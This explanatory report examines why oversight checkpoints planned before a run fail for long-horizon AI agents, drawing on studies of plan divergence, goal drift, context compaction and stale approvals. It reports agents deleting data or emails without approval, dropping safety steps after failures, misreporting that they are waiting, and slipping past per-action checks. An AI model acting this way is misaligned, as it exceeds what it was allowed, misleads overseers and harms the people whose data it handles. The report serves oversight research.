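# Why oversight checkpoints planned in advance fail for long-horizon autonomous agents

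## What is an oversight checkpoint, and what does it assume about the task?

An oversight checkpoint is a point at which an AI agent must stop until an overseer decides whether and how it may continue. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. The overseer is the person or system with the authority to approve or refuse the agent's actions, redirect it or stop it. People often choose the checkpoints before the agent starts, as a client and a builder might agree in advance which stages of building a house need an inspection.

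Choosing checkpoints in advance requires predicting how the work will go. This is easy for a task of a few steps. A long-horizon task needs hundreds or thousands of dependent actions, usually over hours or longer, and the agent meets obstacles and changes its plan along the way. It may then reach the checkpoints after it has already made the important decisions, or never reach them at all.

### How an agent works and how long it runs

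A run is one execution of a task, from instruction to finish, and it works as a loop. Somebody states a goal. A language model drafts a plan and issues a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do one thing, such as running a command or querying a database. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the output. The model reads this output, called the observation, revises its plan if necessary, and issues the next call. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build these systems, describes the cycle as perceive, retrieve, plan, act and observe. In some designs, one agent breaks the goal into parts and others execute them.

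Planning therefore goes on throughout the run. An agent that could not change its plan after a failed test would be of little use, so some departure from the first plan is normal, and its size has to be measured. The loop also determines where the overseer can stop the agent. Every tool call passes through the harness, which can hold the call back until the overseer answers. But each call is just a command, and deciding whether it amounts to "step four of the plan" takes interpretation, which is usually left to the agent.

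*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) measures a task's horizon in steps, meaning the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions with the environment needed to complete it. A task's length can also be measured in hours. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which agents built eleven features of an iPhone app in sequence over 14.6 hours, with the model working for only 26% of that time. A new agent built each feature, taking about eighty minutes on average, while a managing agent ran all night. Tasks in *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build 3D browser games from scratch, also produce runs that last hours. Both measures matter for oversight because more steps give the agent more chances to depart from the plan, and more hours allow more time for the world to change, even while the model is idle.

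*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR found in November 2026 that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures measure task difficulty rather than the agent's running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon by how long a human expert needs for the tasks at which an agent succeeds at a given rate, often 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so by rough arithmetic, a work-week task might take an agent a good part of a day.

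Agents also can't be relied on to finish a task alone. OpenAI says its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, as reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Most everyday use is much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops. In early January 2026, only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. But *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that users of Codex, OpenAI's rival product, were assigning longer tasks. Between the start of 2026 and around the middle of the year, the share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew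 nearly tenfold. More than a tenth of users also managed three or more agents at once at some point each week, so one person may have to oversee several runs at the same time.

### Where people put checkpoints

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new host over a weekend, when few customers are active. On Friday evening an engineer gives the job to an agent, which drafts a plan: copy the data, keep the copy updated with new orders, test it, switch customer traffic to the new host, watch for errors, and delete the old database. As overseer, the engineer sets three points at which the agent must get approval: once for the plan before any work starts, again before switching traffic, and again before deleting the old database. Between those points the agent works alone, while the engineer is at home and can be reached by phone.

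This arrangement has checkpoints at two common places, the plan as a whole and a named step within it. People also put checkpoints just before each risky action and at the finished work.

Approving a plan interrupts the overseer only once, while the task is still fresh in mind. Claude Code, for example, can present a plan for approval. In Blahunka's set-up, the managing agent approved the plan for each feature, so the overseer at that checkpoint was an AI system.

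A plan-step checkpoint is a checkpoint at a named step, such as "before switching traffic". It is hard to say how many products support these. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products deployed as of April 2026, but it has no separate category for plan-step checkpoints.

They did count approval of individual operations during the run, which 15 of the 21 products offer. This is usually done through permission prompts, which are requests to approve one action just before it happens. Asking an agent to rework a program's login code can trigger dozens of these prompts. Zhou and colleagues describe a variant with fewer interruptions, in which the agent runs freely and stops only when it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation.

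When people review only finished work, nobody checks the agent until the end. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of Nuro, a company whose agents work on research code overnight and have finished changes ready for engineers to review by morning.

Wang and colleagues worked largely from public documentation, so their counts show what products offer but give little evidence of what users switch on. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy comes closer to measuring actual use. Anthropic had a Claude model classify nearly a million tool calls by its outside customers, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Having a human in the loop "in some way"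 is a broad category, and Anthropic could not see any review that its customers carried out further downstream.

Those figures are from February. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier replaces the permission prompt. It checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When a call is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include changes to the engineer's database.

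### Steps of a plan and kinds of action

An overseer can specify a stop by its place in the plan, as in "Ask before switching traffic", or by the kind of action involved, as in "Ask before any command that deletes data". The second is an action-type rule, which requires, grants or refuses permission for a kind of action wherever it occurs in the run. Such rules are common. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 21 products let users write policies for the agent and 16 let them set boundaries, such as which directories it may touch. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands through without a prompt.

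Plan-step checkpoints and action-type rules fail in different ways. A plan-step checkpoint works only if the agent reaches the step and recognises it. Somebody or something has to match an actual command to the words "switching traffic", and if the work proceeds differently from the plan, there may be no command that plainly matches. The overseer then gets the request late or not at all. If no request comes, the overseer can't tell whether the agent has missed the checkpoint or is working well and hasn't reached it yet.

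An action-type rule avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent read anything inside a project folder. Software can instantly check every file access against this rule at any point in the task, even if the plan has changed.

Rules based on the type of action tend to stop harmless actions or let harmful ones through, because an action's type is a poor guide to its consequences. Wang and colleagues point out that whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a directory depends on what the project keeps there. Similarly, Anthropic notes that the same command to upload code is routine if the destination is the team's private repository and a leak if the destination is public. Broad rules make the problem worse. Many of the rules that Claude Code users had written allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly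 anything.

The engineer could replace the last approval with a rule based on action type, such as "ask before any deletion on a production system". That rule would catch the deletion of the old database even if the agent had reordered or renamed every step. It would also trigger whenever the agent deleted what a failed copy had left behind.

### What makes an approval meaningful

An overseer can press "approve" without having had any real say. For the approval to count, four things have to be true:

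1. It comes before the decision takes effect. After that, the overseer is only receiving news.
2. The overseer sees what matters, meaning the facts that bear on the choice, in a form that a person can take in with the time available.
3. The overseer can refuse at bearable cost. If a refusal would wreck the project, the request is a formality.
4. The facts approved still hold when the action happens. An approval that was right when given but rests on facts that have since changed is a stale approval.

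These conditions give the overseer an opportunity to exercise judgement, but they don't guarantee that the overseer will use it. Some of the conditions depend on the plan much more than others.

Of a checkpoint's features, its timing depends most on the task going as planned. The engineer put a stop before the traffic switch because, in the plan, customers begin to rely on the new host at that point. The stop comes before the decision only if the decision stays where the plan put it. A permission prompt still comes before the action if the plan changes, because the harness raises it when the agent attempts that action. But it comes before only that one action. If a decision builds up over forty small commands, each harmless alone, there may be no prompt that usefully precedes it.

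How much is lost by refusing depends on the order of the work. Before the switch, the engineer can say no and lose a weekend's work at most, because the plan keeps the old database serving customers until then. A different sequence might not. Review of finished work comes at the end whatever route the agent took, but a refusal then throws away the whole run and comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable loss or effort. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's classification put them at 0.8% of tool calls, which would mean about eight in a run of a thousand calls. That rate covers all kinds of traffic, though, and a database migration could easily contain more.

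The information shown to the overseer depends less closely on the plan. The designer of a plan-step checkpoint decides in advance what the request will show, such as the number of records in each database and the test results. This works well if the risks that arise are the ones expected when the plan was made. A permission prompt shows the current command, so it stays up to date even if the plan changes. But to judge a command, the overseer has to know what the agent is trying to achieve with it, and the approved plan may be the only available explanation. Once the agent has dropped the plan, the overseer is using an outdated explanation to judge the command.

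The plan only partly determines whether the facts behind an approval still hold when the agent acts. An agent could follow every step exactly and still act on a stale approval, because customers and colleagues keep changing things between Friday evening and Sunday night. But the plan does set the expected gap between approval and action. That gap can be seconds for a permission prompt, while for approval of a whole plan it may be the entire weekend, and any delay lengthens it. A standing rule that allows some kind of command has no natural end date, and Wang and colleagues found only two products with any means of narrowing such permissions once users had widened them.

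Wang and colleagues argue that no authorization fixed entirely in advance can be a complete solution, because new sub-goals emerge during a task, outside conditions change and the agent has to replan. This argument from how agents work is hard to fault, but how much the engineer should worry depends on how often and how badly plans break down in practice. If agents nearly always carried out the steps they had announced, in the same order, the three weekend approvals would work fairly well.

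## How far do long agent runs depart from their first plan?

Most measurements of how far agents depart from their plans come from agents that write software, and the results depend heavily on what researchers count. Divergence is any difference, good or bad, between what an agent does and the plan the overseer approved. It comes in three distinct forms.

In adaptation, the agent changes its plan but keeps its goal. For example, the agent moving the customer database might find that its copying tool fails on the largest table, and copy that table in pieces instead. In an execution error, the agent tries to follow the plan but makes a mistake, such as misreading a log and treating a failed copy as complete. In goal drift, the agent stops serving the goal that the engineer set. After a night of failing tests, for example, it might start working only to make the tests pass, and delete the customer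 records that make them fail.

An agent that adapts its plan may need no correction, but the overseer needs to see the new plan because the agreed checkpoints were set for the old one. If the agent made an execution error, the plan was fine and doesn't need revising. The overseer should instead check the actual results, for example by counting the records in both databases, and then have the error repaired. If the agent's goal has drifted, the overseer should stop the run and review what the agent has already done, because any new plan it proposes may also serve the wrong goal. One out-of-place step in a log is rarely enough to determine which response is right.

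### Builds that last for hours

The most direct evidence comes from *3D GameDev Arena*, the game-building benchmark published in November 2026. Its 108 tasks, in 14 genres, each ask the agent to build a playable slice of a larger game, such as a single boss fight. The agent gets only a written specification and some reference images. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each in its own harness. The median build took 2.6 to 7.9 hours and 692 to 1,067 tool calls, depending on the model. The longest run used 14,407 model calls.

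Each build had a planning stage, in which a lead agent wrote a plan but no game code, and an execution stage, in which an agent carried it out. The researchers searched the logs of finished builds for operations in which the main agent did real work with a tool, such as editing a file or running a command. They divided each run into quarters by number of operations and randomly sampled up to eight operations from each quarter, or about 8% of the total.

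A language model reviewed every sampled operation for goal retention and plan adherence. An operation retains the goal if it still serves the task, including any changes approved along the way. It adheres to the plan if it follows the first plan the agent wrote. For each measure, the model labeled the operation aligned, deviating or unclear. Each rate is the share of aligned operations among those the model could judge, weighted for the length of each quarter.

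The quarterly results cover three of the models on the large tasks, meaning the third of tasks with the most complex specifications:

| Model | Measure | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Goal retention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Plan adherence | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Goal retention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
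| GPT-6 Astra | Plan adherence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | Goal retention | 84.5% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Plan adherence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |

GPT-6.1 Sol left its plan more often towards the end of its runs, but nearly all of this off-plan work still served the goal. The agent adapted modestly, typically by working on features approved after it had written the plan. GPT-6 Astra showed no such adaptation in the sample, although its median large build took 1,404 model calls.

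These figures show some adaptation, but they are equally evidence against large drift. If agents tended to lose track of the goal over a thousand steps, goal retention should fall during the run, and it didn't. Kimi K3 scored lowest in the first quarter of the run and then improved. GLM-5.3, which the quarterly table leaves out, scored 100% on goal retention over its full runs. These agents did what their plans said for most of a run, which is some reassurance for an engineer who plans three approvals for a weekend.

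Kimi K3's lapses are more worrying for oversight than for game development. Most of them broke rules about how to work. For example, one agent was told only to plan but started coding. When the researchers excluded such violations, Kimi K3's goal retention over full runs rose from 96.1% to 99.3%. Excluding them is a fair way to test whether the agent forgot the game, but they matter for oversight because a person can approve a plan before work starts only if the agent obeys the instruction to wait.

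The labels are reasonably reliable, with some caveats. A second model reviewed a fifth of the sample and agreed with the first on 92.3% of goal labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.443, because nearly every label was "aligned" and two reviewers would therefore agree most of the time by chance. The two models could also make the same mistake. And because the logs came from finished builds, the sample would miss any run that went too badly wrong to produce one.

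### Steps that agents skip or reorder

Plan adherence in the game study covers only what the agent did, so an agent that skipped testing could still score 100% if everything else it did fitted the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions and changes of order directly.

They used SWE-agent, an open-source harness for coding agents, to fix bugs in real software projects. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers ran four models under eight conditions, which included the standard plan, no plan, plans with a phase missing, added or moved, and a reminder of the plan every five steps. This gave 21,120 runs. Software labelled each action with its phase and calculated three scores between 0 and 1:

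- Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that appear in the run.
- Order compliance is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases either planned or performed, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

Overall compliance is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops would score 0.5 for phases, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.63 overall.

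Even with a reminder every five steps, average compliance ranged from 0.42, for DeepSeek-R1 on bugs it failed to fix, to 0.92, for Devstral-small on bugs it fixed. Every model except Devstral-small tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems, compliance was 13% lower on average, though this comparison covers only 31 bugs. There the two DeepSeek models often alternated between finding code and patching it without reaching validation. In those runs, a checkpoint placed just before validation would never have been triggered.

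Following the plan generally helped. All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, and the regular reminders raised success rates. But some departures were sensible. GPT-5 mini mostly skipped the reproducing test on easy bugs, where the bug report contained enough information, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Each model also had 4 to 16 bugs that it reliably fixed only without a plan. The plan had often led the model to write a faulty test and waste effort trying to pass it, but some of the fixes may also have been in its training data. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial".

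These models are much weaker than the ones in the game study, and the harness's developers, rather than the agent, wrote the plan. Both differences probably increase divergence from the plan. The compliance scores are therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-6 Astra would skip a step, but they do show that skipping is common enough to measure separately.

Tests of web agents distinguish execution error from adaptation more clearly. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested small models on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. When they gave GPT-5-nano good plans based on expert annotations, it completed every step of the plan in only 38.5% of tasks and succeeded at 36.4%. Since the plans were sound, execution errors caused most of the failures. About a third of the agent's actions changed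 nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it tried to open directly didn't exist.

The agent also wrote its own plans and revised them once after a failure. With plans in ordinary language, the share of the human expert's steps that the agent's plan matched exactly fell from 60.6% to 56.1% after the revision. With plans in PDDL, a formal language that spells out what each step requires and changes, it fell from 67.7% to 59.0%. Yet the agent completed more subgoals and more tasks with the revised plans, because it had by then explored the website. In the PDDL plans, the share of expert steps with no counterpart rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. If an overseer had tied an approval checkpoint to one of those missing steps, the agent would not have triggered it, even though its plan had improved.

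### Errors that enter early

A run can also follow its plan closely and fail because the plan was wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the faults, and invented facts or results for 26%.

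In 72% of the runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent replanned and changed its next action but kept the false belief.

An agent can depart from its plan without losing its goal, as in one run the researchers use as an illustration. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

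In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so going back to an earlier saved state would have repeated it. High plan adherence is not reassuring in such a run, and a person who approves the plan in advance may also approve the error.

The annotator was a language model, Claude, and the researchers had no human annotations made under the same protocol to compare it with. For 88 runs, they could compare Claude's answers with existing human labels of the decisive mistake. Claude's answer was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. It was earlier than the human label in 37 runs, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption. Since every run in the sample failed, the study can't show how often runs go wrong.

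Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found a similar pattern when they annotated 1,794 coding-agent runs by hand. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Both studies looked at fairly short runs, though, averaging about 35 steps in the coding study. Eighteen per cent of the way through is step six in a run of that length but step 180 in a run of a thousand steps, when the overseer who approved the plan may no longer be watching. Nobody has yet shown whether the fraction or the step number carries over to longer runs.

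### Tests that try to cause drift

The studies above did not try to pull the agent away from its goal. Tests designed to do so start from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), which put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. The agents then received emails and news articles that favoured a competing goal such as profit, but the messages never ordered them to switch.

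The score for drift through action compares a run under pressure with one in which the agent is left alone. An agent that puts 80% of its available money into stocks that suit its goal when left alone, but 60% under pressure, scores 0.2. A separate score measures drift through inaction, in which an agent keeps stocks it bought for a temporary task when it should sell them because the task is over. All four models drifted to some degree. With a plainly worded instruction to maximise profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift for every model, and the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

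Newer models largely pass this test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated it and found that every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed zero or near-zero drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, many of them continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings. In one variant, several models recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but never sold what the earlier agent had bought. This matters because developers often split long tasks between agents, so one agent starts from another's unfinished work.

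*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a more realistic setting. The agents worked through 12 programming requests under a standing instruction, with arguments against that instruction in the code comments. In one experiment, the instruction was to save time by reusing a stored login check, and the comments contained arguments for better security. GPT-5 mini started with no violations but was violating the instruction in every run by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 hardly drifted in this experiment. In another, however, comments about usefulness led Grok Code Fast 1 to export personal records without anonymising them, against its instructions.

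Although these researchers call all of this goal drift, the agents were still building the requested features and had only dropped a limit on how to build them. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) similarly criticizes drift scores in general because a single number can combine different failures. In commitment drift, the intention has vanished from the text the model is working from. In binding drift, the intention is still in the text but is no longer connected to the thing it concerns. For example, an agent might remember that it must delete the old database but lose track of which server holds it. Repeating the goal should help with a forgotten intention, but it wouldn't tell the agent which server to leave alone.

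### What an average can hide

GPT-6 Astra may have occasionally deviated from its goal despite its perfect score. If it finished all 36 large tasks, the reviewers saw at most 1,152 of its operations from those tasks. Finding no deviations in a sample of that size is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in 400. The sampling rate implies that an average run had roughly 400 such operations, so the model could still have averaged about one off-goal operation per run.

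Average adherence gives the same weight to reading a file and deleting a database. Irreversible actions seem to be so rare that even a very small share of off-plan work could include all of those in a run. GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence was also lowest in the last quarter of a build, and a plan like the engineer's puts both the traffic switch and the deletion of the old database near the end. The average over builds could also be the same whether a model strays a little in every build or abandons the plan for the whole last quarter in about one build out of twelve.

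Agents are also more likely to lose some kinds of instruction than others. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run outgrows this window, the harness usually has the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Each of the game builds went through compaction several times.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what compaction summaries leave out. Agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Among the models whose runs compacted often enough to judge, more frequent compaction made no measurable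 difference to task scores for the two with the largest context windows. The agents could reread their own files to recover what they were building, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

Summaries in 44 real coding sessions showed the same pattern, dropping 6.2% of the users' requirements for what to build and 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues couldn't show that losing a rule led agents to break it, because the cheating they observed began before the first compaction.

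In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, the step that replaces earlier context with a summary. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the loss of the instruction explains much of the problem but not all of it.

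The agent in those 30 sessions was still tidying the inbox, as the user had asked, but it had usually lost the checkpoint. A goal-retention score that excludes rules about how to work would not count any of the deletions against the agent.

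## How does a departure from the plan defeat a checkpoint?

People place checkpoints along the route they expect an agent to take, so an agent that takes a different route can do serious damage without approval even if it remembers every instruction to stop. It may meet a danger that no checkpoint covers, or do something irreversible before it reaches the checkpoint meant to prevent that. It may also act on an approval that no longer fits the facts, or ask for approval when refusing would do too much harm. All four could happen in the weekend database migration, where the engineer has approved the plan but the agent must still ask before it switches the traffic and before it does the final deletion.

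### A new danger with no checkpoint

Suppose the company's firewall blocks the copying tool from reaching the new host on Friday night. The plan doesn't mention the firewall, because the engineer expected the connection to work. The agent loosens the firewall rules until any computer on the internet can try to connect to the database, and the copy runs normally. Neither remaining checkpoint applies, since the agent hasn't switched traffic or deleted the old database. When it asks to switch traffic on Sunday, the record counts match and the tests pass, but the database has been exposed for two days.

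In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and this single call erased both the production database and the backups on the same volume. The crisis lasted 30 hours. Anyone planning checkpoints for routine work in staging would have had little reason to put one before the deletion of production data.

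The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway had a feature that delayed deletions so that customers could undo them, but the agent's call went through an interface that deleted the volume at once. Whether a customer could undo a deletion therefore depended on which interface the agent used. Railway has since changed this.

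*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested how often agents drop a protection when something goes wrong. The researchers gave seven models 12 kinds of task, each with a protective step, such as scanning a report for sensitive information before uploading it or checking access rights before querying a database. When they made the protective step fail, the agent went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). For database queries, the rate was 22.2%. Further tests with failures at random points produced nine more cases. In 39 of the 50 cases, the agent still finished the task, so an overseer who looked only at the result would have noticed nothing wrong.

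In a follow-up with four of the models, whenever an agent dropped the protection, it did so in a new response after reading the failure message, so the loss happened during replanning. Repeated failures made some models drop the protection more often. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 7 of 36 runs when the step could fail only once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times.

These rates depend heavily on the model. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with a targeted failure, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped it from the start in 25 of 36. Across all seven models, a third of runs lacked the required protection even when the researchers caused no failure, so changes of plan explain only part of the problem. Most of the models were small or fairly old, so the best current agents may do better.

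### An irreversible action that comes too early

The engineer foresaw that deleting data was dangerous and put a checkpoint before the last step of the plan, which deletes the old database. Suppose that on Saturday morning the copying stops because the old host's disk is full. To free space, the agent deletes a folder of old snapshots, which are saved copies of the database from earlier dates, and the copying resumes. The agent will still stop on Sunday night to ask whether it may delete the old database, but the company has already lost its only copies from before the weekend.

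Losing the snapshots also weakens the checkpoint before the traffic switch. An engineer may accept the risk of moving to the new host because they think the company can restore a snapshot if the data turns out to be corrupt. On Friday, the engineer decided that the request should show record counts and test results, neither of which would reveal that the snapshots are gone.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to keep a database's disk use under control and finds a backup volume that is 95% full. The agent wrongly takes the folder name "active" to mean that backups are still in progress, and deletes the only restore points in use. It has permission to run the deletion command, and the command matches the approved patterns, so a check of the command's form would approve it.

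Deletions are also common in reports of real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files, and 39% involved deletion. Of all the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss. People are more likely to report bad accidents, so these figures can't show how often agents cause such losses in ordinary use. In the reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so an overseer can't count on an agent to mention the damage in its next approval request.

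An agent can take the right actions in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues give the example of an agent that must back up a file before changing it. If it changes the file first and then copies it, it has performed both operations and produced a backup, but the original contents are lost.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reduces the problem to whether the agent has selected a version of a program that nobody has reviewed and whether customer traffic goes to the selected version. The rules allow the agent to select an unreviewed version and to direct traffic to whatever it has selected, but both conditions must not be true together without a review. A checker that considers each action separately will approve both and allow the forbidden combination. To prevent this, it has to keep track of what the agent has already done. A person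 answering permission prompts one at a time has the same problem.

### An approval that goes out of date

Computer security researchers distinguish the time of check, when a system confirms that something is safe, from the time of use, when it acts on that result. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies this distinction to agents, which read the state of a file or calendar in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming nothing has changed. An approval becomes stale in the same way. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a business application approves marking an invoice as paid, and the company then puts the vendor on a blocklist. An agent that still carries out the update is acting without current authority.

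A departure from the plan can make an approval stale by delaying the approved action. The engineer might approve a traffic switch for the early hours of Sunday, when almost nobody is shopping, but the agent then has to copy a large table in pieces and isn't ready until Monday morning. A departure can also directly change the facts on which the approval was based. After the engineer approves the switch, the agent might find a fault in the orders table and copy it again, so the record counts and test results the engineer saw describe a copy that no longer exists.

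Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how quickly approvals become outdated. They used five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change: a wireless sensor network, a cloud-computing simulator, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults, an image-recognition system and a system that assigns jobs to servers. At each step, a controller proposed an action and a fixed program judged whether it was acceptable. In the sensor network, for example, packet loss (the share of data lost in transit) could not exceed 10%. The researchers then judged the same action again under the conditions recorded up to ten steps later.

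After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in the job system and 48.4% in the sensor network, with the other three in between. These figures include refusals that would have become approvals. Of the approvals that were correct when given, 3.4% to 24.7% were no longer correct.

To prevent this, the researchers gave each approval a validity horizon, an estimate of how many steps it will remain valid:

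`horizon = min(cap, margin / max(rate, floor))`

The margin is the distance between the current measurement and the limit. The rate is a running average of the measurement's change per step, in either direction, with 10% weight on the latest change and 90% on the previous average. The floor keeps the horizon finite when the measurement isn't changing, and the cap sets a maximum horizon. If the measurement is at or beyond the limit, the approval is not valid. When an approval is older than its horizon, rounded down to whole steps, the system takes a fallback action instead.

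As an example with invented numbers, suppose the engineer approves the traffic switch provided the new host receives orders no more than 60 seconds after the old one. One step is a minute, the floor is 0.5 seconds per minute and the cap is 30 minutes.

- The new host is 24 seconds behind, so the margin is 36 seconds.
- The delay had been changing by an average of 3 seconds per minute, but in the last minute it changed by 12. The new rate is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.9 seconds per minute.
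- The horizon is 36 / 3.9 = 9.2, which rounds down to 9 minutes.

If the agent is ready to switch after 12 minutes, the approval has expired. If the new host had been 54 seconds behind and the delay had been changing at the same rate, the approval would have lasted only one minute. If the delay had hardly been changing, the floor would have given a horizon of 72 minutes, and the cap would have cut that to 30.

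With this rule, the share of expired approvals after eight steps fell from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. A system could achieve the same by refusing nearly everything, so Shraga and colleagues also compared how well the sensor network performed. A fixed deadline for all approvals reduced its average score from −960 to −1,200, and a rule that considered only the margin reduced it to −1,050. The full rule left the score at −960 and let no expired approvals through, but they made this comparison in only one of the five systems.

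The horizon is also only an estimate. In the worked example, a rush of orders could add 40 seconds of delay in one minute, and the agent's approval would still seem valid for several more minutes. The formula also wouldn't account for a colleague starting to use the old database for a financial report, because that doesn't affect the delay.

These results apply to human approvals only by inference, because the approver in the main experiment was a fixed program and a step was one cycle of a simulator. The researchers point out that the problem can affect any delayed approver whose verdict depends on changing conditions, which would include a person who answers by phone an hour later. But a person's approval often depends on many facts, some of which aren't numerical. The experiments support the idea that approvals expire at very different speeds, though the engineer can't use them to predict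 how many hours a Friday approval will last.

### Does every extra step make an approval less reliable?

A toy calculation shows why long runs are a concern. Suppose an approval relies on one fact, and each step has a 1% chance of making that fact false. If the steps are independent and nothing restores the fact, the chance that the approval is still valid after *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ. That is 0.90 after 10 steps, 0.37 after 100, and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000, which is a normal length for the game builds that agents now complete.

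The simulations give some reason to doubt that real approvals behave like this. In the marketplace system, 16.5% of verdicts had changed after one step. If every step had a separate 16.5% chance of flipping the verdict in either direction, about 48% would differ from the original after eight steps, but only 32.7% did. One likely explanation is that approvals close to the limit change much sooner than those with a wide margin.

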